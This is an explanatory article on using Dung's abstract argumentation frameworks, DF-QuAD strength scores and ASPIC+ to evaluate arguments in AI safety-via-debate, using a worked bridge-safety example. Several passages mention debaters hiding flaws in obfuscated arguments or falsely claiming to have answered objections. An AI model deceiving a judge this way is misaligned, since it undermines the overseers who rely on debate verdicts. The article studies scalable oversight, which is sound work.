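# Structured and Abstract Argumentation Frameworks for Evaluating Arguments in AI Debate

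## What does a judge have to check in an AI debate?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which of them argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. The judge has to work out which of the conflicting arguments to accept, and an argumentation framework is a formal method for doing this. The standard version comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung meant it both as an account of how people argue and as something a computer could run.

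### The debate game

Some tasks are easy to supervise because a person can show the system what to do. Others, such as a robot's backflip, are beyond the person's own abilities, but the person can still recognise a good result. Supervision is harder when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person would then have to judge whether it is real, and the criticism may have flaws of its own. Irving and colleagues treat debate as the natural result of letting systems criticise each other's criticisms. The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

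In an AI debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". Only one system can win, so each gains exactly what the other loses.

The two answers usually conflict, but the rules allow both systems to give the same answer. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage, since neither system then has to defend something false. Experimenters often assign opposing sides anyway to see whether the honest side wins.

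Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After each of these statements, a judge might have wrongly thought the matter settled. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

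Neither debater in this exchange lists everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. All the points and counterpoints would form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. The hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess the moves in Go can still learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game.

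The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. The systems improve by debating copies of themselves, and the winner receives a reward. After training, users need only the opening answer, so the debate can be dropped. Because human judging time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts. Later researchers have also used a weaker language model as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. They point out that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it rewards flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward.

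All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, two systems that each play the best reply to the other should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Buhl and colleagues list what researchers would still have to establish before a developer could rely on this, including that human verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough, and that a debater cannot succeed with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. They do not think anyone can make a strong case on this basis yet, and experiments on whether debate helps judges have given mixed results.

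### Debate without a judge

The word "debate" also refers to a different technique. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of a language model the same question, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it to revise its own. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy got the total wrong, and the other correctly calculated 595. The first copy changed its answer to 595 after reading that solution and going through a further round of revision. The aim was for the copies to reach a common answer, so none had an opposing side to defend and no third party judged them.

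If the copies still disagree at the end, a majority vote usually decides the answer, and researchers dispute whether discussion adds much to the vote. Du and colleagues reported 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic with discussion and 69.0% with a majority vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found the reverse with a different model. Five copies scored 99% by voting, but 76% when they read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. Across seven benchmarks, they attribute most of the technique's gains to voting. They also offer a proof that if each copy treats its peers' answers as evidence and updates accordingly, its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next.

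We can learn little about judged debate from either result, because Choi and colleagues model a group of equals pooling their opinions, whereas Irving and colleagues rely on two opponents with opposing incentives and a separate judge. Judged debate can also involve voting, but the vote is on who won. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes tests with panels of three to seven judges, some of which deliberated while others voted independently.

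### Arguments and their parts

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is safe. Debater A argues that it is safe because all sensor readings are below the limit, which normally means the bridge is safe (A1). Debater B replies that sensor 3 was out of calibration, so the readings do not show that the bridge is safe (B1). Debater A responds that sensor 3 was in calibration because the log shows that engineers recalibrated it that morning (A2).

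Each of these is an argument in the logician's sense, meaning one or more premises that someone offers as a reason for a claim. A premise is a statement that the argument takes as given. The claim, which many authors call the conclusion, is the statement the arguer wants to establish. The inference step is the move from the premises to the claim. People often leave this step unspoken, as B does here, and it helps to write it out.

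| Argument | Premise | Inference step | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All sensor readings are below the limit. | Readings below the limit normally mean that the bridge is safe. | The bridge is safe. |
| B1 | Sensor 3 was out of calibration. | If a sensor was out of calibration, the readings do not show that the bridge is safe. | The readings do not show that the bridge is safe. |
| A2 | The log shows that engineers recalibrated sensor 3 that morning. | A sensor that the log shows as recalibrated is normally in calibration. | Sensor 3 was in calibration. |

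Entailment is the strongest relation premises can have to a claim: if the premises are true, the claim must be true too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the example that all humans are living beings and all living beings are mortal, therefore all humans are mortal. No further information can undermine that argument as long as its premises remain true. Support is a weaker and more general relation, in which one statement or argument counts in favour of another but need not guarantee it.

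A1 supports its claim but does not entail it. Even if every reading is below the limit, as the premise states, one extra fact about sensor 3 can take away the reason for believing the claim. Logicians call such a step defeasible, meaning that it normally holds but can fail in a particular case. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, gives a similar example about Peter, a professor of economics who says that lower taxes raise productivity. We believe him because experts are usually right within their field. If we then learn that Peter has political ambitions, and we also think that such people are often unreliable about taxes, we have to withdraw the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how much ordinary argument works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing view that strict deduction is the exception outside specialist fields, but also names philosophers who think strict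 deduction is common.

One argument attacks another when it conflicts with it. Prakken distinguishes attacks by whether they target a premise, the claim or the inference step. B1 attacks A1's inference step. It doesn't dispute the readings or give any reason to think the bridge is unsafe, so a judge who accepts B1 learns only that A1 fails to establish its claim. A report of a cracked girder, by contrast, would attack the claim that the bridge is safe. A2 attacks B1's premise, because sensor 3 cannot have been both in and out of calibration when it took its reading. A2 helps A1 only by removing an objection, and gives no new reason to think the bridge is safe.

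### Premises, inferences and objections

A judge has to check whether an argument's premises are true, whether they support its claim, and whether any objection to it still stands. A long tradition in logic asks only whether the premises are true and whether they entail the claim. An argument that passes both tests is sound, and on this view a good argument is a sound one. *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, by the informal logician Ralph Johnson, recalls how badly this standard served him and his colleagues when they taught it to undergraduates in the late 1960s. A1 shows part of the problem. It can never be sound, because its premise does not entail its claim, yet an engineer might reasonably act on it. The engineer would also want to know whether anyone has raised an objection that still stands. On Prakken's account, an argument warrants its conclusion only if it is properly constructed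 and its proponent can defend it against counterarguments.

**Is each premise true?** In the bridge debate, the judge has to find out what the readings were, what state sensor 3 was in, and what the log contains. The wording of the arguments cannot settle any of this. When material is too long for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, such as part of a web page, but they insist that the method works only if debaters cannot fake what they reveal. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden. A judge may also fail to check material that is available. Elasky and colleagues gave their judges both the problem and the proposed answer, and in the pairings where debate brought no benefit, the judges checked much less once a critic had joined in. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony when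 they should have checked whether it was correct.

A judge has to check whether a claim follows from its premises, and can sometimes do this without knowing whether the premises are true, or even what they mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree on whether the free functor is therefore unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this conclusion follows from the points the debaters agree on. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and the unease is justified, because a skilled debater might hide a flaw in a step that only looks logical.

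People also have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A judge who has crossed the bridge every day for years may accept A1 just because they already believe the bridge is safe. Because A1's step is defeasible, the judge cannot justify it by logic alone and needs some idea of how reliably low readings indicate a safe bridge.

**Does every objection have an answer?** B1 is an objection to A1, and A1 would fail if B1 went unanswered. A2 answers B1 and nobody answers A2, so A1 stands again. In Prakken's terms, A2 reinstates A1. Irving and colleagues add a rule that a debater who exposes a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments has done enough to win, however many other arguments the opponent gave. Competitive debates between people instead penalise a speaker who leaves points unanswered. Irving and colleagues need their rule to keep debates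 short, but they suspect that human judges will find it unnatural. A judge may go on believing a moving point that was never refuted, even after a duller point from the same debater turns out to be misleading. The rule is also a poor fit for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where losing one piece should not defeat the rest. For such cases they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

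A judge may have to check the content of a reply to tell whether it answers an objection. Suppose the readings date from the night before the recalibration. Then A2 does not answer B1 even if the log is accurate, because sensor 3 may have been out of calibration when it took the reading that matters. A judge who only noted that B had objected and A had replied would miss this.

### What the two kinds of framework record

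An abstract framework of the bridge debate contains three arguments, A1, B1 and A2, and two attacks, drawn as arrows from B1 to A1 and from A2 to B1. *Introduction to structured argumentation* (Besnard, Garcia and colleagues, 2014) explains that this approach treats every argument as atomic and takes the arguments and attacks as given. It can help the judge with objections, since applying an acceptance rule to the two attacks shows that A1 and A2 stand and B1 falls. It doesn't help with premises or inferences, and if whoever drew the arrow from A2 to B1 overlooked the timing of the readings, the result will be wrong. A structured framework also contains the premises, steps and claims from the table and derives the attacks from them, so B1 attacks A1's inference step and A2 attacks B1's premise. The judge can then check whether each claim follows by the stated rules, but still needs knowledge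 of bridges to decide whether low readings normally mean a safe bridge. Neither kind of framework can establish that a premise is true, but the structured one lists the premises, so the judge knows to ask for the calibration log and the times of the readings.

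## How does an abstract framework decide which arguments stand?

An abstract framework accepts an argument if other accepted arguments counter every attack on it. Dung took the idea from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". It is easy to see who had the last word in a short exchange, but much harder when dozens of arguments attack one another, some of them in circles. Dung's definitions cover both cases.

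### Dung's definitions

A framework pairs a set of arguments with a set of attacks. Each attack is an ordered pair of arguments, with the attacker first. In the bridge debate, the arguments are {A1, B1, A2} and the attacks are {(B1, A1), (A2, B1)}.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. {A1, A2} is conflict-free, but {A1, B1} is not, because B1 attacks A1. A set defends an argument if its members together attack all of that argument's attackers. {A2} defends A1 because A2 attacks B1, A1's only attacker. Even the empty set defends A2, because A2 has no attackers.

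A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The admissible sets here are the empty set, {A2} and {A1, A2}. {A1} alone is not admissible, since it contains no answer to B1. Admissibility is a low bar, because the empty set always clears it, so Dung defines four kinds of extension that ask for more:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. It represents a confident reasoner who believes everything they can defend.
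- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

In the bridge debate, {A2} is admissible but not complete, because it defends A1 and leaves it out.

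### The bridge debate, step by step

You can find the grounded extension of a finite framework by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the set with all the arguments it defends, until it stops changing.

1. The empty set defends only the arguments that nothing attacks. A2 is the only one, so the set becomes {A2}.
2. {A2} defends A2, and it also defends A1, since A2 attacks A1's only attacker. The set becomes {A1, A2}.
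3. {A1, A2} defends A1 and A2 and nothing else. B1 stays out because neither A1 nor A2 attacks A2. The set has stopped changing, so {A1, A2} is the grounded extension.

In *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, Yu, van der Torre and Markovich explain the same reasoning as a gunfight. A fighter survives if all their attackers are dead, and dies if at least one attacker is alive. Survivors are labelled "in", the dead are "out", and anyone whose fate the rules don't settle is "undecided". A2 is in because it has no attackers, so B1 is out, and therefore A1 is in.

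Each new reply can reverse the result. If Debater B answered A2 and Debater A had no response, B1 would stand and A1 would fall again, even though the new argument doesn't attack A1 directly. Dung calls this an indirect attack on A1.

All four kinds of extension give {A1, A2} in this debate. Dung proves that they agree whenever a framework is well-founded, which for a finite framework means that no chain of attacks leads back to its start. If every statement in a debate attacks only earlier statements, the framework has no such loops, and the judge doesn't have to choose between the four kinds of extension.

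### Attacks that run in circles

Loops appear as soon as two debaters defend incompatible answers. Suppose Debater B argues that the bridge is unsafe because an inspector found a cracked girder (B2). If we set aside B1 and A2 for now, A1 and B2 attack each other because their claims contradict. {A1} is admissible because A1 attacks B2 back, and {B2} is admissible for the same reason. Both sets are preferred and stable. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, so none can enter at the first step. Dung calls the preferred semantics credulous and the grounded semantics sceptical. Neither helps a judge who has to name a winner, since the grounded extension is empty and the two preferred extensions give no reason to choose one side over the other.

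When two arguments attack each other, a third can break the tie. In Dung's example, representatives of two warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government because it doesn't recognise his. She replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side wins yet. He then adds that her government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it enters the grounded extension whether or not it is true. His original argument follows at the next step, and he wins the dispute.

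Three-way loops behave differently. Three inspectors, X, Y and Z, might each argue that another's instruments are faulty, so that X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X. To accept X, we must also accept an argument that attacks Z. Only Y does, but X attacks Y, so we can't accept both. We can't accept Y or Z either, for the same reason, so the only admissible set is the empty one. It is both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension. There is no stable extension, because a stable extension must attack every argument outside it and the empty set attacks nothing.

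Dung argues that a stable extension can be missing even when the knowledge base contains no mistake, although many logicians used to take its absence as a sign of one. His example is a love triangle in which each person prefers the next. No pairing among the three is stable, but the description of their preferences may be accurate. He attributes the missing extension to "controversial" arguments, which indirectly attack and indirectly defend the same argument. In the inspectors' loop, X attacks Y directly, but it also indirectly defends Y if we follow the arrows once more around the loop. A finite framework without controversial arguments always has a stable extension.

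Yu and colleagues combine the two kinds of loop. Arguments a and b attack each other, and b also attacks c. Arguments c, d and e form a three-way loop in which c attacks d, d attacks e and e attacks c.

| Framework | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: A2 attacks B1, B1 attacks A1 | {A1, A2} | {A1, A2} | {A1, A2} | {A1, A2} |
| A1 and B2 attack each other | empty; {A1}; {B2} | empty | {A1}; {B2} | {A1}; {B2} |
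| Three inspectors | empty | empty | empty | none |
| Two joined loops | empty; {a}; {b, d} | empty | {a}; {b, d} | {b, d} |

In the last row, the stable semantics rejects a even though nothing in the three-way loop of c, d and e attacks a or b. It does so because accepting b is the only way to give every argument in that loop a definite status. A judge might reasonably think that the loop should not affect whether a beats b.

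An argument can also attack itself, as a debater would by saying that nothing said in this debate is reliable. If such an argument is the only one attacking B, Dung's definitions don't allow B to be accepted, because no admissible set contains an answer to the self-attacker. Dung left this as an open problem, remarking that one could argue for accepting B. In 2020, Ulbricht and his colleagues proposed a repair called weak admissibility, which he describes in *Formal Argumentation in Symbolic AI*. It requires an answer only to attackers that are themselves serious candidates for acceptance, so B can be accepted without answering the self-attacker, but it is much harder to compute than Dung's admissibility.

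### Settling one argument by discussion

The step-by-step method works through the whole framework, but a two-player game can be used to check a single argument. In a simple version, the proponent puts the argument forward, and the players then take turns attacking the argument the other has just played. The proponent may not play the same argument twice. A player with no legal move loses. In a finite framework, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can win however the opponent plays.

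For the bridge, the proponent plays A1. The opponent's only move is B1, the proponent replies with A2, and the opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins. In the conflict between A1 and B2, the proponent plays A1 and the opponent plays B2. Only A1 attacks B2, and the proponent has already used it, so the proponent loses and A1 is not in the grounded extension. The ban on repetition stops the proponent from winning just by using an argument to defend itself. Caminada and Podlaszewski restate the standard in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*: an argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent of it.

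*Argumentation semantics as formal discussion* (Caminada, 2017) describes how other semantics correspond to other types of discussion. In games for preferred extensions, for example, the proponent can reuse an argument, so A1 can answer B2 repeatedly. This is consistent with A1 belonging to one of the two preferred extensions.

In the simple game, one win by the proponent proves little if the opponent chose a poor line of attack. To show that the argument stands, the proponent must have a reply to every possible attack, and to every possible attack on that reply. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* presents a game in which a single win by the proponent is enough to show that the argument is in the grounded extension. The number of moves grows in proportion to the number of arguments in the proponent's defence, whereas earlier games could need exponentially many moves.

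AI debate relies on a similar hope about a single path through the tree of arguments. But the players in a discussion game choose from a fixed list of arguments, and the framework specifies in advance which arguments attack which. AI debaters make up their arguments as they go, and can claim to have answered an objection when they haven't. Caminada's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an AI debate unless someone checks that each reply is a real attack.

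### Adding support and strength

Dung's frameworks record only attacks. Suppose Debater A also points out that a load test last week found no sagging (A3). This gives the judge a new reason to think the bridge is safe, but it attacks nothing Debater B has said. A bipolar framework has a second set of arrows for support, so it can include one from A3 to A1.

A quantitative framework also gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. A formula then combines this with the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters to produce a final strength. One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to help people compare options in complicated decisions without the sudden jumps in strength that an earlier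 formula could produce.

Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, give the calculation in two steps. The first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, vₐ. If their final strengths are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, then

vₐ = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

For example, two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75. An argument without attackers has vₐ = 0. The same formula turns the supporters into a number vₛ. The second step adjusts the starting strength v₀:

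- If vₐ ≥ vₛ, final strength = v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ)
- If vₛ > vₐ, final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ)

An argument loses a fraction of its starting strength if its attackers are stronger than its supporters, and gains a fraction of the distance between its starting strength and 1 if its supporters are stronger.

Suppose the judge gives A2 a starting strength of 0.7, B1 0.8 and A1 0.6. The calculation begins with the arguments that nothing attacks, like the search for the grounded extension:

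- A2 has no attackers or supporters, so it stays at 0.7.
- B1 has one attacker, at 0.7. Its final strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24.
- A1 has one attacker, now at 0.24. Its final strength is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.456.

If we add the load test, with strength 0.5, as a supporter of A1, vₛ is larger than vₐ by 0.26, and A1's strength rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.704.

Loops are harder to evaluate because each argument's strength depends on the others'. Rago and colleagues find the strengths by solving a set of simultaneous equations, using a version of DF-QuAD where every argument starts at 0.5. They sketch a proof that a finite framework always has a solution, and conjecture that it has only one. This version gives A1 and B2 a strength of one third each when they attack each other, and gives the same strength to all three inspectors in the three-way loop. It therefore doesn't distinguish between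 the two loops, whereas the preferred and stable semantics treat them very differently.

### Why A1 recovers fully in one case and partly in the other

Under DF-QuAD, B1 would cut A1's strength from 0.6 to 0.12 without A2, and A2 brings it back only to 0.456. A2 removes 70% of B1's strength, and the remaining 0.24 reduces A1's strength by 24%. The grounded extension restores A1 completely, because one accepted attacker is enough to put B1 out, and an argument that is out has no effect on the arguments it attacks.

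A1 would recover fully if A2 had a strength of 1, since B1 would then drop to 0. If all starting strengths are 1 and the framework has no supports and no loops, DF-QuAD gives a strength of 1 to exactly the arguments in the grounded extension and 0 to the rest. The grounded semantics treats every unanswered argument as certain. Full recovery is right if the judge has seen the calibration log and knows it is genuine, but if the judge only moderately trusts the log, some doubt about sensor 3 should remain, and it makes sense for A1 to end up weaker than it was before the objection.

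The two methods also treat weak evidence differently. Under the grounded semantics, one unanswered objection is enough to reject an argument, however weak the objection and however many other arguments support the same conclusion. Under DF-QuAD, a weak objection lowers an argument's strength only slightly, and several weak supporting arguments can add up. DF-QuAD therefore suits cases built from many small pieces of evidence, which the rules of AI debate handle badly.

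The choice of semantics can decide the debate. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses DF-QuAD to judge debates and counts a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. A1 fails by that rule because its strength is 0.456, although it is in the grounded extension. The cut-off is a convention, and a strength of 0.456 does not mean there is a 45.6% probability that the bridge is safe.

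Han and colleagues also describe another formula, the quadratic energy semantics, which adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. If the difference has size z, the starting strength moves a fraction z² / (1 + z²) of the way towards 1 when the supporters are stronger, or towards 0 when the attackers are. In the bridge debate, this leaves B1 at 0.54, more than twice its strength under DF-QuAD, and A1 at 0.47. If we raise A2's starting strength from 0.7 to 0.8, A1 ends at 0.504 under DF-QuAD and 0.485 under quadratic energy, so the two formulas lead to opposite verdicts.

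### The case for abstraction

Abstract argumentation ignores the content of arguments when deciding which ones stand. *Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2022) calls it a rather crude way to represent arguments, but attributes its influence to its generality. Dung showed that several logics for reasoning with incomplete information are special cases of his theory. They include an early system by the philosopher John Pollock, several versions of logic programming, and Reiter's default logic, whose rules apply unless there is evidence to the contrary. These logics build arguments in different ways, but once the arguments and attacks are specified, the same definitions determine which arguments stand.

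The theory also applies to problems that don't look like arguments. In a game where players form coalitions, one division of the winnings dominates another if some group of players would all do better under it and can enforce it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a solution as a set of divisions in which none dominates another, and each division outside the set is dominated by one inside it. If we read "dominates" as "attacks", a solution is a stable extension. Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every such game had a solution, but a mathematician later constructed a ten-player game with none. Dung could offer preferred extensions as a replacement because he had proved that every framework has one.

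Dung also splits the work between one unit that generates the arguments and attacks and another that works out which arguments are acceptable. The second unit needs only two rules: an argument stands if it is not defeated, and an argument that stands defeats whatever it attacks. Someone can therefore change how arguments are generated without changing how they are evaluated.

Many extensions of Dung's frameworks can also be translated back into the basic kind. Suppose Debater B objects that sensor 3 took its readings before the recalibration (B3). This objection targets A2's attack on B1. Yu and colleagues describe a method called flattening, which replaces such an attack with extra arguments. Here we would add "A2's attack on B1 fails" and "A2's attack on B1 succeeds". A2 attacks "fails", "fails" attacks "succeeds", and "succeeds" attacks B1. B3 then attacks "succeeds". Nothing attacks A2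 or B3, so both stand, "fails" and "succeeds" both fall, B1 stands, and A1 falls. Yu and colleagues even compare attack graphs to Turing machines, describing the graphs as a universal model of reasoning, as Turing machines are of computation.

That comparison is too favorable. Ulbricht points out that attacks between single arguments can't capture some formalisms' features, such as several arguments that defeat another only in combination. Even when a formalism can be translated, the resulting graph may be too large to manage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Dung's theory works poorly when applied directly to some realistic cases, including exchanges among several agents.

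It is also practical to leave out the inner structure, because nobody may know it. A judge can often see that one statement objects to another without being able to list the premises of either. Some evidence, such as a photograph or a witness's overall impression, is also hard to break down into premises and rules. In one of their methods, Han and colleagues treat each retrieved piece of evidence as a single argument, without working out the reasoning inside it. A language model marks which pieces contradict each other, and each contradiction becomes an attack by the more credible piece on the less credible one.

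### What has to come from outside

Everything in this approach depends on inputs that the framework can't check, starting with someone's decision about what counts as one argument. Suppose Debater B repeats the calibration objection in different words, and the judge enters it as a second argument with the same starting strength and the same reply from A2. The grounded extension still accepts A1. Under DF-QuAD, the two copies combine to 0.42 and lower A1 from 0.456 to 0.35, although Debater B has added nothing new.

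Someone also has to draw the arrows that show which arguments attack which. If the timing objection is missing, every semantics in the table accepts A1. The arrows don't record why one argument attacks another, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the graph alone.

Quantitative frameworks also need starting strengths. Han and colleagues get theirs from language models, while a method they compare against starts every argument at 0.5. In the bridge example, raising A2 from 0.7 to 0.8 is enough to move A1 above 0.5 under DF-QuAD. To choose between those two values, the judge has to decide how far to trust the calibration log, and DF-QuAD has no rule for deciding that.

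## How does a structured framework build arguments and attacks?

A structured framework starts from statements and inference rules. Its definitions then determine which arguments exist and which attack which, so nobody has to specify the attacks by hand. ASPIC+ is a general framework of this kind that grew out of ASPIC, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, extended the project's work to include attacks on premises, as well as preferences between arguments. Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, explain a later version. Users choose their own logic, rules and preferences, and ASPIC+ defines how to combine them.

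Encoding the bridge debate in ASPIC+ reveals a conflict that was missing from the graph of A1, B1 and A2. Whether A1 stands then depends on a decision the judge must make.

### Building arguments

To use ASPIC+, you have to supply:

- **A language.** This is a set of statements, each of which has a negation. The negation of p is written ¬p.
- **Strict rules**, written with →. If the statements on the left hold, the statement on the right holds without exception.
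- **Defeasible rules**, written with ⇒. If the statements on the left hold, the statement on the right presumably holds.
- **Names for the defeasible rules.** The name d1 doubles as a statement meaning "rule d1 applies here", so ¬d1 means that it doesn't apply.
- **A knowledge base.** It contains axioms, which are certain and which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which are uncertain and open to attack.

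Every statement in the knowledge base is an argument by itself. If you have an argument for each statement on the left of a rule, you can join them into a larger argument for the statement on the right. This larger argument is a tree with premises at the bottom and the claim at the top, and the smaller arguments are its subarguments.

In Modgil and Prakken's example, we see a man called John in Holland Park while jogging one morning. Our senses are usually accurate, so we conclude by a defeasible rule that he was in Holland Park. Holland Park is in London, so we conclude by a strict rule that he was in London. Then Jan tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If John was in Holland Park, he was certainly in London, so Jan's report can only be used to attack the earlier, defeasible step. We then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park and that Jan is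 his friend. Jan has a reason to lie, so the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth doesn't apply to him.

The rules can be specific to one case or can express general patterns of reasoning, which philosophers call argument schemes. Each scheme comes with questions that a critic should ask. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that someone is an expert in a field, that they assert something, and that the assertion falls within their field. The conclusion is that the assertion is true. Prakken treats the scheme as a defeasible rule and each question as a pointer to a possible attack. Asking whether the person is an expert challenges a premise. Asking whether other experts agree may turn up an argument for the opposite conclusion. Asking whether the person is reliable may reveal an exception to the rule, as when the economist Peter turned out to have political ambitions.

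### From attacks to defeats

ASPIC+ has three kinds of attack:

- **Undermining:** the attacker's conclusion negates one of the target's ordinary premises.
- **Rebutting:** the attacker's conclusion negates the conclusion of a defeasible step in the target.
- **Undercutting:** the attacker concludes that a defeasible rule used in the target doesn't apply.

An attack on a subargument is also an attack on every argument that contains it. Strict steps cannot be attacked, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict step has to attack something earlier in the argument.

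An attack counts as a defeat if it succeeds after we take preferences into account. Undermining and rebutting attacks succeed unless the judge strictly prefers the attacked subargument to the attacker. Undercutting attacks always succeed. Prakken explains that otherwise a weak undercutter could end up in the same extension as its stronger target. We would then accept both an argument that uses a rule and an argument that the rule does not apply.

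A judge has to compare arguments at the exact point where they conflict. If a long argument rests on one doubtful premise and someone attacks that premise, the judge should compare the attacking argument with the premise, whatever they think of the rest of the argument. A graph of whole arguments doesn't show where the conflict lies, so Prakken argues in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation* that a general model of preferences cannot leave the structure of arguments unspecified.

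The last step is to draw an abstract framework whose nodes are all the arguments and whose arrows are the defeats. Dung's semantics then determine which arguments are accepted.

### The bridge debate in ASPIC+

The encoding needs four statements:

| Symbol | Statement |
|---|---|
| low | All sensor readings are below the limit. |
| safe | The bridge is safe. |
| m | Sensor 3 was out of calibration. |
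| log | The log shows that engineers recalibrated sensor 3 that morning. |

It also needs three rules:

- d1: low ⇒ safe
- s1: m → ¬d1
- d2: log ⇒ ¬m

The knowledge base contains low, m and log, because these are the claims the debaters assert without giving a reason. All three are ordinary premises. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes similar dialogue systems, which collect the speakers' assertions in a public store from which either side can build arguments.

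Rules d1 and d2 are defeasible because the debaters' versions contain the word "normally". Debater B's rule, s1, has no qualification, so we made it strict. As a result, Debater A can attack B1 only at m. If we thought Debater A might reply that the other sensors are enough to show the bridge is safe, we should have made s1 defeasible too.

The definitions now give us six arguments:

| Argument | How it is built | What it attacks |
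|---|---|---|
| low | premise | nothing |
| log | premise | nothing |
| m | premise | A2, by rebutting its conclusion |
| A1 | low ⇒ safe | nothing |
| B1 | m → ¬d1 | A1, by undercutting d1 |
| A2 | log ⇒ ¬m | m and B1, by undermining the premise m |

The attack from m to A2 is new. A2 concludes that sensor 3 was in calibration, and m is by itself an argument that it was not, so each attacks the other. Prakken notes that, in general, if an argument attacks an ordinary premise and its last step uses a defeasible rule, the premise, taken as an argument, rebuts its attacker.

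Without a preference between m and A2, each defeats the other. The grounded extension contains only low and log, which nothing attacks. A2 can't enter because only A2 itself defeats m, and A1 can't enter because it depends on A2 to defeat B1. One preferred extension includes A1 and A2, and the other includes m and B1. A judge who relies on the grounded extension has to leave the bridge claim undecided.

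A preference breaks the tie:

| What the judge prefers | Defeats involving m and A2 | Grounded extension | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | m and A2 defeat each other; A2 defeats B1 | low, log | undecided |
| A2 | A2 defeats m and B1 | low, log, A2, A1 | accepted |
| m | m defeats A2 | low, log, m, B1 | rejected |

The abstract graph had a single arrow from A2 to B1, and every semantics accepted A1. That matches only the case where the judge prefers A2. The graph correctly had no arrow from B1 to A2, since B1 itself does not attack A2, but B1's premise does, and it had no node of its own. Whoever drew the graph had therefore assumed that the log outweighs Debater B's word, and the graph did not show that this was an assumption.

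The timing objection, that sensor 3 took its readings before the recalibration, is also easier to express in ASPIC+ than in the abstract framework, where we had to add two artificial arguments about whether A2's attack succeeds. The objection states an exception to d2, so we can add the premise "early" and the strict rule early → ¬d2, which together undercut A2. An undercut succeeds regardless of preferences, so we reject A2 even if the judge prefers it to m. We then accept m and B1 and reject A1.

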